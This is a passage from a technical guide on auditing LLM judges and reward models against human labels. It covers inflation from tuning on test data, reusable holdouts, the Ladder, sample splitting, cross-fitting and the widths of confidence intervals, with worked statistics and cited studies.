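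The way the researchers picked the sentences also complicates the comparison. Most of the models' sentences were good, so a random sample would have contained mostly fives. To avoid this, the team balanced both samples using DeepSeek's first scores, adding extra sentences that DeepSeek had rated low. Some of those were good sentences that DeepSeek had misjudged. The samples therefore probably contain more of DeepSeek's mistakes than of any other judge's, and the kappa of 0.350 may understate how well it judges ordinary sentences. This can't explain the fall by itself, since both samples were designed the same way. But it is consistent with overfitting, because the team could revise the prompt until it corrected such mistakes in the tuning sample, and nobody did that for the held-out sample.

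Overfitting is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall, but 0.2 is a poor estimate of its effect. Running DeepSeek's first, untuned prompt on both samples would help settle this, because if its kappa also dropped by 0.2, tuning was not the cause.

### A held-out set that helped to choose the judge

The researchers made Kimi their main judge, partly because its agreement had stayed stable on the held-out sample. Kimi's score of 0.711 therefore came from labels that had influenced its selection. The harm is probably slight, because cost seems to have mattered more than a lucky score. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both samples but was too expensive to run on every sentence, and Kimi had only the fourth-highest kappa on the held-out set. A team that had chosen the judge with the highest held-out score would have needed a third set of labels to certify it.

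The choice of judge changed the study's main result. With Kimi as the judge, sentences about counterfactual facts scored 0.049 points lower than sentences about true ones. With DeepSeek, the gap was 0.177 points, which would have supported a claim that models resist facts they don't believe.

Even the smaller gap measured with Kimi may come from the judge itself. On the 648 labelled sentences, Kimi scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences about counterfactual facts only 0.16 points higher. That difference in leniency is about four times the effect the study set out to measure. A single agreement figure can't reveal such a bias, whichever labels it comes from. A team comparing two conditions has to check the judge against people in each one.

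### The best of 20 equal judges

Picking the best-scoring of several finished judges inflates its measured agreement with people, even if nobody edits a prompt. Suppose a team has 20 judges, each of which would agree with people on 80% of new items, and tests them all on the same 100 labels. Each score has a standard deviation of four percentage points due to chance (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100). If the judges make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 87.5% on average. The team would then report about 87.5% agreement for a judge that will agree with people on only 80% of new items.

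In general, if *k* equally good judges have true agreement *a* and the team has *n* labels, the expected best score is roughly:

$$a + c_k\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Here *c* with subscript *k* is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 judges, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For a true agreement of 80%, the best observed scores are:

| Labels | Best of 5 judges | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
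|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 300 | 82.7% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 10,000 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 81.0% |

The number of labels affects inflation more than the number of judges does. With 100 labels, going from 20 judges to 100 adds 2.5 points of inflation. Going from 100 labels to 500 removes more than 4 of the original 7.5 points.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it will rank first nearly every time, and its score will be almost unbiased.

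It also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but real judges tend to fail on the same items. Correlated mistakes shrink the inflation because they affect all the scores together. If the 100 items happen to be easy, every judge scores higher, which doesn't help any one of them win. Only luck that differs between judges influences the choice. If *ρ* is the correlation between two judges' mistakes, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*).

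*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 models for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. If the 20 judges' mistakes were equally correlated, the best judge would average about 84.7% on 100 labels instead of 87.5%.

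Judges that share a model or a prompt are probably at least as similar. In the Charles University study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same score with high and low reasoning on 87.8% of the tuning sentences, although each version matched the human score on only about two-thirds of them. Choosing the best of twenty rewordings of one prompt may therefore inflate the best score by only a point or two, while choosing among unrelated models could come closer to the figures in the table.

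### Measured inflation from tuning on test data

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied the effect of tuning ordinary classifiers on the test set. No comparable experiment seems to exist for prompted judges. They tuned *hyperparameters*, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. For each of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and picked the best one twice, once by validation score and once by test score. They then compared the test scores of the two picks, and repeated everything 30 times on new random splits.

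| Benchmark | Examples in the whole dataset | Inflation, lowest to highest across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

Inflation was generally larger on smaller datasets, as the formula predicts. RTE is the closest in size to a typical audit set, but its test sets were still larger than many audit sets.

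When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. Across the five benchmarks, only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and the models in each pair were too close to separate anyway. When they tuned only one model at a time this way, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. Tuning every judge on the audit labels therefore protects their ranking, but it can still certify a judge that should fail. If every judge's measured agreement rises by two points, the order stays the same, but a judge whose true agreement is 79% passes an 80% threshold.

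Selection can also leave a team with a worse judge than it started with, because a version that fits the labels by luck may displace a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this in the records of several large tuning studies. In about 60% of runs, the final setting did as well on separate test data as any setting that had ranked first earlier. In about 10%, it did worse than the first setting tried. These shares leave out runs in which tuning brought almost no improvement at any point. The problem was worse with small datasets, so a team with a few hundred labels should test its tuned prompt against its first one on fresh items.

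### When each attempt depends on the last score

Prompt tuning reuses the labels over several rounds, and each new version of the prompt depends on how the earlier ones scored. This is called *adaptive reuse*, and it can distort the audit far more than picking the best of 20 finished judges, which uses the labels only once.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much with an attack that never looks at a label. The attacker needs only the overall score of each attempt:

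1. Write many lists of yes-or-no verdicts by flipping coins.
2. Ask for the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that agree with at least half of the hidden labels.
4. For each item, give the verdict that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list does slightly better than chance on these labels by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 300 labels and 100 lists, the final verdicts would agree with about 63% of the labels, compared with about 57% for the best single list. Either way, agreement on new items would be 50%, because all the verdicts come from coin flips.

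Mania and colleagues give general rates for the largest error. With *k* models fixed in advance and *n* labels, it grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). With an adaptive strategy like the attack, it can grow as fast as √(*k* / *n*). Trying 100 times as many models multiplies the second rate by ten, but only roughly doubles the first if *k* was already about 5.

A developer might collect every instruction that raised the score and merge them into one prompt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated a similar strategy. An analyst had 10,000 training points and 10,000 test points, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst kept only features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and built a simple classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on both sets, although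 no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data because the labels were random. The test score was inflated because the analyst had checked each feature on the test set, a step that seems careful.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the test labels. Applied to judges, it would work like this:

1. The team divides its labels into a building set, which developers can read freely, and a holdout, which only the algorithm can read. It also sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget.
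2. A developer submits a judge, and the algorithm computes its agreement on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than the threshold, plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the figure from the building set. The developer learns only that the holdout gave a similar result.
4. If they differ by more, the judge has probably overfitted. The algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
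5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise keeps any single label from influencing the answers much, so a developer can't learn enough about the holdout to fit it. Testing a judge that doesn't overfit doesn't use up the holdout, so the team can test a very large number of such judges. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and estimated the classifier's accuracy to within the four-point threshold.

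That simulation had a holdout of 10,000 points. With 300 labels in each set, the agreement figures for a judge that has not been overfit and whose true agreement is 80% would differ by more than four points about 22% of the time by chance, and each false alarm would use up some of the budget. The formal guarantee calls for far more labels. If a team wants to test 20 judges with a budget of one and be 95% sure that every answer is within five points, Dwork and colleagues' theorem gives a holdout of about 4.5 million labels. The constants in the proof are very cautious, and their own simulation used looser settings, but no loosening will make the guarantee useful for a few hundred labels.

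### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler mechanism for the public leaderboards of machine-learning contests. It gives accurate scores only for improvements, which is enough for a leaderboard:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as two points, and keeps the labels hidden.
2. A participant submits a judge, and the organiser computes its agreement.
3. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new figure, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best.
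4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best, and the participant learns only that the new judge was not clearly better.

The best score can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, and answers that report no rise reveal almost nothing. This defeats the coin-flip attack, which depends on learning whether a list scored 51% or 49%.

A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically. It compares the new judge with the previous best item by item and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. With 300 labels, if exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of the items, one standard error is about 1.8 points, so the new judge has to match at least six more labels than the previous best. Blum and Hardt tested this version with an attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the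 Ladder's error stayed within the normal range of chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest about photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking almost matched the original.

The Ladder's guarantee also needs more labels than most audits have. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number required grows in proportion to the number of accounts and inversely with the cube of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of five points with one account takes about 1 / 0.05³, or 8,000 labels. Five developers who have separate accounts and share what they learn would need five times as many. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the rate by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks with the number of labels to the power 0.4 instead of one third. With 300 labels, this reduces the error by about a third, again ignoring constants.

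A small team can still borrow the Ladder's rule informally by ignoring any improvement smaller than one standard error and not recording the score. This limits how closely a prompt follows the noise, though it gives no guarantee. It works only if the developers see nothing but scores. Both the Ladder and Thresholdout fail if someone follows the usual advice on prompt tuning and reads the hidden items on which the judge disagreed with people. Any items read this way belong in the building set.

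### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Early researchers of adaptive reuse expected it to do visible harm. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Participants submit many entries against one test set, and the organisers rank the final entries on another. The paper said that comparing results on the two sets often revealed significant overfitting.

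Later and broader evidence mostly contradicted this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a follow-up study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that found little sign of substantial overfitting, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports the same conclusion for classification contests. Image benchmarks gave similar results, even though researchers had tuned models on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new images collected by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, probably because the new images were slightly harder. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most past results to learn from. But the order of the models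 barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

Reuse probably did so little harm for several reasons. Mania and colleagues showed that similar models make similar mistakes. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers come close to running the Ladder by accident, because they mostly check whether a new model beats the previous best and forget the ones that don't. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test set with many possible answers is also harder to overfit.

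The size of the test sets may matter most. Mania and colleagues calculated that a team could test 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the truth, provided the team chose all the models before testing any. With 300 labels, the 95% margin of error for a single judge that scores 80% is 4.5 percentage points.

### Why small audit sets are different

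This good record is only partly relevant to a judge's audit. Candidate judges that make similar mistakes should be less prone to overfitting, as image models are, and most teams try tens of prompts, not thousands. But judge audits lack other protections. Chance errors are about 13 times larger with 300 labels than with ImageNet's 50,000. Judges usually choose between two or three answers, while ImageNet has a thousand classes. People who tune prompts often read the labels themselves, while contest participants see only a score.

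Another difference is that an audit has to get the number right, while a benchmark only has to rank models correctly. The evidence that reuse is harmless is mainly about rankings. The new image test sets provide little evidence about whether reuse inflates scores by two or three points, because a much larger drop from harder images would hide an inflation of that size.

Such an inflation may be no larger than the audit's ordinary error. Fregonara and colleagues found that in 35 of 40 cases, tuning on the test set added less than the normal variation between runs. But ordinary error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and readers can allow for it if the team states the number of labels. Selection raises the score every time, and the margin of error doesn't include that increase. Reusing labels is therefore tolerable for choosing among judges on a few hundred labels, as long as the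 team doesn't use the winner's score from that comparison to certify it.

### Calibrating a panel instead of picking a winner

A team can avoid choosing a winner by keeping all its judges and using the labels to learn how much weight each one deserves. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, does this for judges that choose between two answers. If a judge was right on *c* of *n* labelled pairs, its vote adds or subtracts the following amount from the log-odds that the first answer is better:

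$$w = \log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$$

With 100 labels, a judge that was right 80 times has a weight of 1.35, and one that was right 60 times has a weight of 0.40. A judge that was right only 30 times has a weight of −0.83, so its votes count in reverse. Suppose the first judge prefers answer A and the other two prefer B. The weights in favour of A sum to 1.35 − 0.40 + 0.83 = 1.78, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. This calculation treats the judges' mistakes as independent and tends to be overconfident, so Li then fits a correction that adjusts the probabilities to match the labels.

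Li compared panels of 38 to 174 judges with only the best five from each, on four benchmarks. Half of the labels went into ranking, weighting and calibration, and the other half into evaluation, over 100 random splits. The measure was log loss, the average penalty for giving the right answer a low probability:

| Benchmark | All judges | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
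| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel did best each time, because even a weak judge's disagreement helps to identify doubtful items. Picking the best judges could still give higher plain accuracy before calibration. The losses are also remarkably low for benchmarks meant to be difficult, corresponding to a typical probability of 98% or more for the right answer. Human preferences are much noisier, so the advantage of a full panel could be larger or smaller there. Running 20 judges also costs 20 times as much as running one.

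With few labels, the rule for combining the judges has to stay simple. Seven judges voting yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes. With 300 labels, a table with a separate estimate for each pattern would have little more than two labels per entry on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler weighting rules for a panel of seven judges. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The table had lower error on artificial data where the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges' votes, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

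Calibrating a panel removes the inflation from picking the luckiest judge, but the weights and the correction will still fit the labels that produced them slightly better than they fit new labels. Zhu and colleagues use some labels to order the judges, some to fit the combination rule, and some to choose among the finished panels. None of these labels can certify the panel that is finally chosen, so in their experiments they keep a fourth set to test it.

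## Sample splitting and cross-fitting

*Sample splitting* divides the labelled items so that one part is used to build the evaluator and another to audit it, as Zhu and colleagues do when they keep their fourth set of labels for testing. This satisfies the independence condition, but the audit labels can't improve the evaluator, and the other labels can't make the audit more precise. *Cross-fitting*, which Zhang and colleagues used to detect memorised labels, recovers much of this lost information by using each part of the data in turn for the audit.

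Suppose a team has 1,200 human comparisons of chatbot answers, four for each of 300 prompts. It wants to train a reward model and report how often the model agrees with people on new prompts. The true figure, which the team doesn't know, is 80%.

### Splitting the labels into three parts

1. Before looking at any labels, the team shuffles the 300 prompts and assigns 150 to training, 75 to tuning and 75 to the audit. Each prompt takes its four comparisons with it, so the parts contain 600, 300 and 300 comparisons.
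2. The team trains its candidate reward models on the training part.
3. It uses the tuning part for every choice, such as when to stop training, which candidate to keep and where to set a threshold.
4. It freezes the chosen model.
5. It runs the frozen model on the audit part once and reports the agreement with a margin of error.

The tuning part is separate from the audit part because the winning candidate's score on the tuning part is probably too high, just as the top score among 20 equally good judges probably overstates that judge's accuracy. When an evaluator needs little training, most of the labels can be kept for the audit. *HARVE* (2026), which edits reward models to make them harder to fool, used 157 pairs of answers to work out the edit and 79 to choose its strength. That left 548 pairs from the same categories for the final evaluation.

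Teams often break the split after a disappointing audit by improving the judge and rerunning it on the same items. The guide *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) instead tells teams to tune the judge on data that doesn't overlap with the human-labelled items in their study, and to check an improved judge on another held-out set.

### Keeping whole prompts on one side

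The team randomly splits the data by prompt rather than by comparison, because Singh and colleagues found that familiar prompts can raise a judge's score even when the answers are new. Each conversation should also stay whole, since every turn includes the earlier ones as context. If the evaluator is meant to represent people in general, all of an annotator's labels should go into either the training set or the audit set.

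In some datasets, splitting by user also keeps conversations and prompts together. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* split two such datasets this way, both containing prompts that people wrote and their choices between the answers. The users had supplied about 41 comparisons each in one dataset and 178 in the other, so a random split of the comparisons would have put nearly every user on both sides.

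Splitting is harder when the data is grouped in two ways, such as by prompt and by annotator. Suppose ten annotators each labelled 120 of the team's 1,200 comparisons, spread evenly over the prompts. To audit on new prompts and new annotators at once, the team could hold out a fifth of each. Only 48 comparisons would then have both a held-out prompt and a held-out annotator, and 768 would have neither. The team would have to discard the other 384, which have one but not the other. Most teams would do better to split by prompt and buy a small extra batch of labels from new people.

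In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings of news summaries from a judge's internal activations. The data had 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about the same 100 articles. They split these at random, balancing by rating, into 1,280 for training and 320 for testing. Because they did not group the summaries by article, practically every test article also appeared in training. In most cases the classifiers agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own scores did. For coherence, with Qwen 3.5 as the judge, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for the classifier and 0.59 for the judge.

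Some of that lead may come from recognising an article or a system, which the judge could not have learned to do from the ratings. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge the risk and explain that grouping would have left too few summaries at each rating level. Splitting the articles 80 to 20 would have given parts of the same sizes as the ones they used, but with a less even spread of ratings. That seems acceptable, though the 16 systems would still have appeared in both parts.

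### The margin of error on 300 comparisons

If the 300 audit comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error at 80% agreement would be:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300}} \approx 0.045$$

That is 4.5 points either way. But the audit has four comparisons on each of 75 prompts, and a model that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right. Let the correlation be 0.3. The variance of the number right out of four is then four single variances plus twice the covariance of each of the six pairs, or 4 + 12 × 0.3 = 7.6 single variances instead of 4. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*. For groups of *m* items with correlation *ρ*:

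$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$$

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, from 4.5 points to 6.2. The 300 comparisons are worth about 158 independent ones (300 / 1.9). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this idea of an effective sample size to Kish (1965) and notes that it also applies to panels of judges, since judges that make the same mistakes add few effective votes.

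The team can get the standard error without knowing the correlation. It calculates the share of comparisons the model got right on each prompt, takes the standard deviation of those 75 shares, and divides by the square root of 75. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.276, which again gives a margin of 6.2 points.

The same formulas show how large an audit has to be at 80% agreement:

| Margin wanted | Independent comparisons | Comparisons in groups of four, correlation 0.3 |
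|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 120 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 468 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 1,300 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 2,920 |

Adding comparisons to the same prompts soon stops narrowing the margin. With an unlimited number of comparisons on the 75 audit prompts, the margin would still be 5.0 points. A team buying 300 new audit labels should therefore spread them over 300 prompts, which brings the margin back to 4.5 points.

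### An audit with ten questions

The drug-discovery judge described in the previous section was audited on a proper split, but the audit was so small that it proved very little. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tuning raised the judge's alignment with people by 0.06 on ten held-out questions. The judge gives every answer four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the audit rests on 40 scores. One half-point disagreement lowers the average by 0.0125, so the whole gain is equivalent to removing about five such disagreements.

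Suppose the tuning corrected five scores and made none worse. If tuning had no real effect and each changed score was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Even this most favourable case misses the usual 5% threshold, and the calculation treats the four scores of one answer as independent. An audit with a single yes-or-no verdict per question would be less informative, since eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement anywhere from 44% to 97%.

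The ten audit questions weren't fully independent of the judge either. The team picked Gemini 3.1 Pro from four candidate models by its agreement on all 30 labelled questions. Those 30 came from a pool of 100, made by rephrasing each of 20 original questions four times, and the paper describes no step to keep versions of the same question on the same side of the split. If the team drew both sets at random, about six of the ten audit questions would have had another version among the 20 used for tuning.

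Other figures in the paper are hard to use as support. The drop in completeness disagreements from seven to five seems to cover all 30 questions, including those that supplied the judge's examples, because the average bias reported after tuning, −0.08, is five half-points divided by 30. The baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Before tuning, the judge differed from the majority vote on 16 of the 120 scores for the 30 questions, always by half a point, which gives an alignment of 0.93. The reported alignment on the ten audit questions is 0.80, which would require all 16 disagreements to be on those ten. More likely the two figures come from different calculations, such as a majority of three runs for one and a single run for the other.

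Five experts made 700 separate judgments for the study. Given that effort, a team would understandably want to use each label for both training and auditing.

### Cross-fitting with five folds

1. The team shuffles the 300 prompts into five *folds* of 60, each with 240 comparisons.
2. It sets the first fold aside and trains a reward model on the other four, which hold 960 comparisons.
3. It runs this model on the 240 comparisons in the first fold. The results are *out-of-fold predictions*, because the model that made them never trained on that fold.
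4. It does the same for the other four folds, with a new model each time. Every comparison now has one out-of-fold prediction.
5. It compares all 1,200 predictions with the human labels and reports the agreement.
6. It trains a sixth model on all 1,200 comparisons and puts that one to use.

Four times as many audited comparisons halve the margin of error:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1200}} \approx 0.023, \qquad 0.023 \times \sqrt{1.9} \approx 0.031$$

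The margin of error is 2.3 points if the comparisons are independent and 3.1 points if they are correlated within prompts. If the audit result is 80% and the team needs to show at least 75%, the 3.1-point margin is small enough, since the interval runs from 76.9% to 83.1%. The three-part split would give an interval of 73.8% to 86.2%, which extends below 75%.

The same procedure can fill in missing labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses five folds to predict labels for every text in a collection, including the unlabelled ones, as a step towards correcting estimates the way cross-prediction does.

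Cross-fitting requires repeating every step that depends on labels in each round, from choosing few-shot examples to deciding when to stop training. Software can repeat these steps, but a person who rewrites a judge's prompt by hand would have to forget every disagreement they read in the first round before starting the second. Cross-fitting is therefore of little use for hand-tuned prompts.

### A figure for the recipe

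Nobody has tested the sixth model. The 1,200 predictions came from five other models, each trained on a slightly different four-fifths of the data, so their agreement with the human labels measures how well this training procedure tends to work.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, examined how much a team can learn from such a figure about the particular model it ends up with. Cross-validation means scoring each fold with a model trained on the others. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they proved that, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the final model's true error. In that setting, two teams with the same items but labels from different annotators could swap their cross-validated figures, and each would know just as much about its own model as before. The figure is still informative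 because it estimates the average error of models trained on similar datasets, and the final model's error is usually near that average.

A reward model is very different from linear regression, so the exact result doesn't carry over. Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the final model's error in simulations with logistic regression, and also a weak one when they added a penalty on large weights to linear regression. The gap matters more when the models vary more from one training run to the next. A team can measure this variation without labels by running the five copies on a few thousand new prompts and counting how often they prefer the same answer. If they nearly always agree, the sixth model will probably behave like them.

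Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, make the same distinction between a training algorithm and a fitted model. A large enough holdout set makes it easy to evaluate one fitted model, but evaluating the algorithm with limited data is fundamentally hard unless training is so stable that the fitted models hardly vary. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, start from one model's score on its own held-out data and use the scores of models from other random splits to make that estimate more precise. In their simulations, the combined estimate did about as well as or better than either component alone.

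The five copies also trained on less data than the sixth model, which usually makes the reported figure slightly too low. If agreement rises by one percentage point each time the training data doubles, going from 960 comparisons to 1,200 adds a third of a point. The effect is larger when data are scarce. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, a logistic regression with 20 inputs, trained on 100 data points, had a true agreement rate of 71.3%. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an average estimate of 69.6%, and a single split, with 80 data points for training and 20 for testing, gave 66.7%.

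Retraining after a three-part split creates the same mismatch. If a team audits a model trained on 600 comparisons and then trains a new one on all 1,200, the audit results are for a model it won't use. Bates and colleagues find that the interval becomes slightly too narrow for the new model, but they don't consider this a practical concern. Their conclusion applies if the team reruns the same automatic procedure, but not if it changes the settings when retraining.

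### Why the interval can be too narrow

The margin of 3.1 points accounts for similarity between comparisons within a prompt but treats different prompts as independent, which isn't quite true after cross-fitting. A mislabelled comparison in the first fold helps train the four models that score the other folds, and it can push all four towards the same mistakes.

Very small correlations are enough to matter, because there are so many pairs. Suppose that the outcomes on any two comparisons from different prompts had a correlation of just 0.001. Each comparison has three partners on its own prompt and 1,196 on others, so the design effect becomes:

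$$1 + 3 \times 0.3 + 1196 \times 0.001 \approx 3.1$$

The margin rises from 3.1 points to 4.0, but the team can't see this in its results. As Bates and colleagues note, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation can't provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance.

The simple interval failed badly when Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 data points with 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. To estimate the right width, Bates and colleagues hold out each fold in turn, cross-validate on the rest, and measure how far the resulting estimate is from the held-out fold's error. With ten folds, this takes 100 training runs for each random division of the data, and they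 used 200 divisions. That many runs is feasible for a small calibrator but not for a large reward model.

The simple interval can be too narrow or too wide because it omits terms that can be positive or negative. These terms capture how each data point affects the models it helps to train, and O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derive them in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. In their simulation, the terms made up 45% of the variance for one measure, the squared error of predicted probabilities, so a correct interval would have been about 35% wider.

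Two common remedies don't work. Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds and looking at the spread of the results measures only the variation caused by the random splits, which can be tiny when the real uncertainty is large. Using fewer folds, so that the training sets overlap less, doesn't help much either. O'Connell and Speiser show that, under fairly general conditions, the number of folds doesn't affect the main part of the variance. More folds do bring each copy's training data closer to the full set, but they require more training runs.

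In Bates and colleagues' simulations, the corrected intervals were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the simple ones. Multiplying the team's 3.1 points by those factors gives 3.8 to 5.9 points. The team probably needs a smaller correction, since most of those simulations had far fewer data points. But even at 5.9 points, cross-fitting would be slightly more precise than the three-part split, at 6.2 points.

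### Tuning inside the folds

Out-of-fold predictions give a fair test of a recipe that the team fixed in advance. If the team cross-fits 20 settings and reports the best score, it has again used the audit labels to choose a setting. If all 20 settings were 80% accurate and made independent mistakes, the best score on 1,200 independent comparisons would average about 82.2%. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) calls the resulting difference between validation and test performance an adaptivity gap.

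*Nested folds* prevent this by repeating the tuning inside each round:

1. The team sets one outer fold of 60 prompts aside.
2. It divides the remaining 240 prompts into four inner folds and cross-fits all 20 settings on those.
3. It picks the setting with the best inner score and trains a model with it on all 240 prompts.
4. It runs that model on the outer fold, whose labels have influenced neither the training nor the choice.
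5. It repeats this for the other outer folds and reports agreement over all 1,200 comparisons.
6. To get the model it will use, it tunes once more on all 300 prompts, with ordinary cross-fitting, and trains on everything.

The outer rounds may end up with different settings, which is acceptable because the reported figure describes the whole procedure of tuning and training. The amount of computation is a bigger drawback. Each outer round takes 20 × 4 + 1 = 81 training runs, so the audit needs 405 runs and the final model another 101. With a three-part split, the team would train 20 models and audit one of them.

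Calibration can undo the separation between training and audit labels. Suppose the team fits one rule to turn its 1,200 out-of-fold scores into probabilities. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that every label has now helped to fit the rule, even though each score came from a model that hadn't seen the corresponding label. To audit the calibrated scores on the first fold, the team has to fit the rule without that fold. The scores used to fit it must also come from models trained without that fold, which again requires inner folds.

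### Reuse, splitting and folds compared on 200 labels

An experiment from October 2026 compared direct reuse, splitting and cross-fitting on the same task. In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) correct a classifier's stated probabilities in two stages. The first stage fits a general correction to labelled examples. The second uses the labels of similar examples to determine how far to adjust the first stage's output. Both stages need labels, and the experiment had 200.

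With direct reuse, the first stage learned from all 200 examples and the second stage judged it on the same 200. With a split, each stage had 100. With five-fold cross-fitting, the second stage saw only out-of-fold outputs from the first, and the first stage was then refitted on all 200 for use on new data. The averages over 20 random seeds were:

| | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 0.332 | 64.9% |
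| 50/50 split | 0.096 | 68.2% |
| Five folds | 0.076 | 70.2% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. An error of 0.332 means the stated confidence was off by 33 percentage points on average.

These figures measure how good the finished calibrator was, not how much an audit on reused labels would have overstated its quality, so 0.332 minus 0.076 is not an estimate of optimism. Reusing the labels made the calibrator itself worse. The first stage was a flexible tree-based model that could fit its own 200 labels closely, so its probabilities probably seemed to need no adjustment on those labels. The second stage would then have left these overconfident probabilities almost unchanged.

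Most of the improvement came from no longer reusing the labels, whether through sample splitting or cross-fitting. The further gain from cross-fitting, 0.020, is smaller than the typical variation between seeds, though with 20 seeds it is probably real. The experiment used ordinary classifiers and deliberately paired a flexible first stage with few labels. Reusing labels would do much less harm to a language-model judge whose calibration consists of one threshold.

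The effect was smaller in *PAVE* (2026), which trains robots with the help of a critic, a model that estimates how well a recorded attempt is going. The critic's average error on separate attempts was 0.054 when it had trained on the same recordings it later labeled, and 0.048 with two folds. Using five folds lowered the error only slightly further, to 0.047.

### When to prefer each procedure

Splitting suits a team that has to vouch for one specific evaluator, such as a judge that will decide which answers reach customers. The audit then tests only that evaluator, and a simple confidence interval computed by prompt is valid. Splitting is also the only realistic option if people rewrite the evaluator's prompt by hand or if one training run already strains the budget.

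Splitting reduces the audit's precision very little when the evaluator is a prompted judge. Tuning such a judge might take only 25 of the 300 prompts, which leaves 1,100 comparisons for the audit and a margin of error of 3.3 points. Cross-fitting would reduce that margin to 3.1 points at best.

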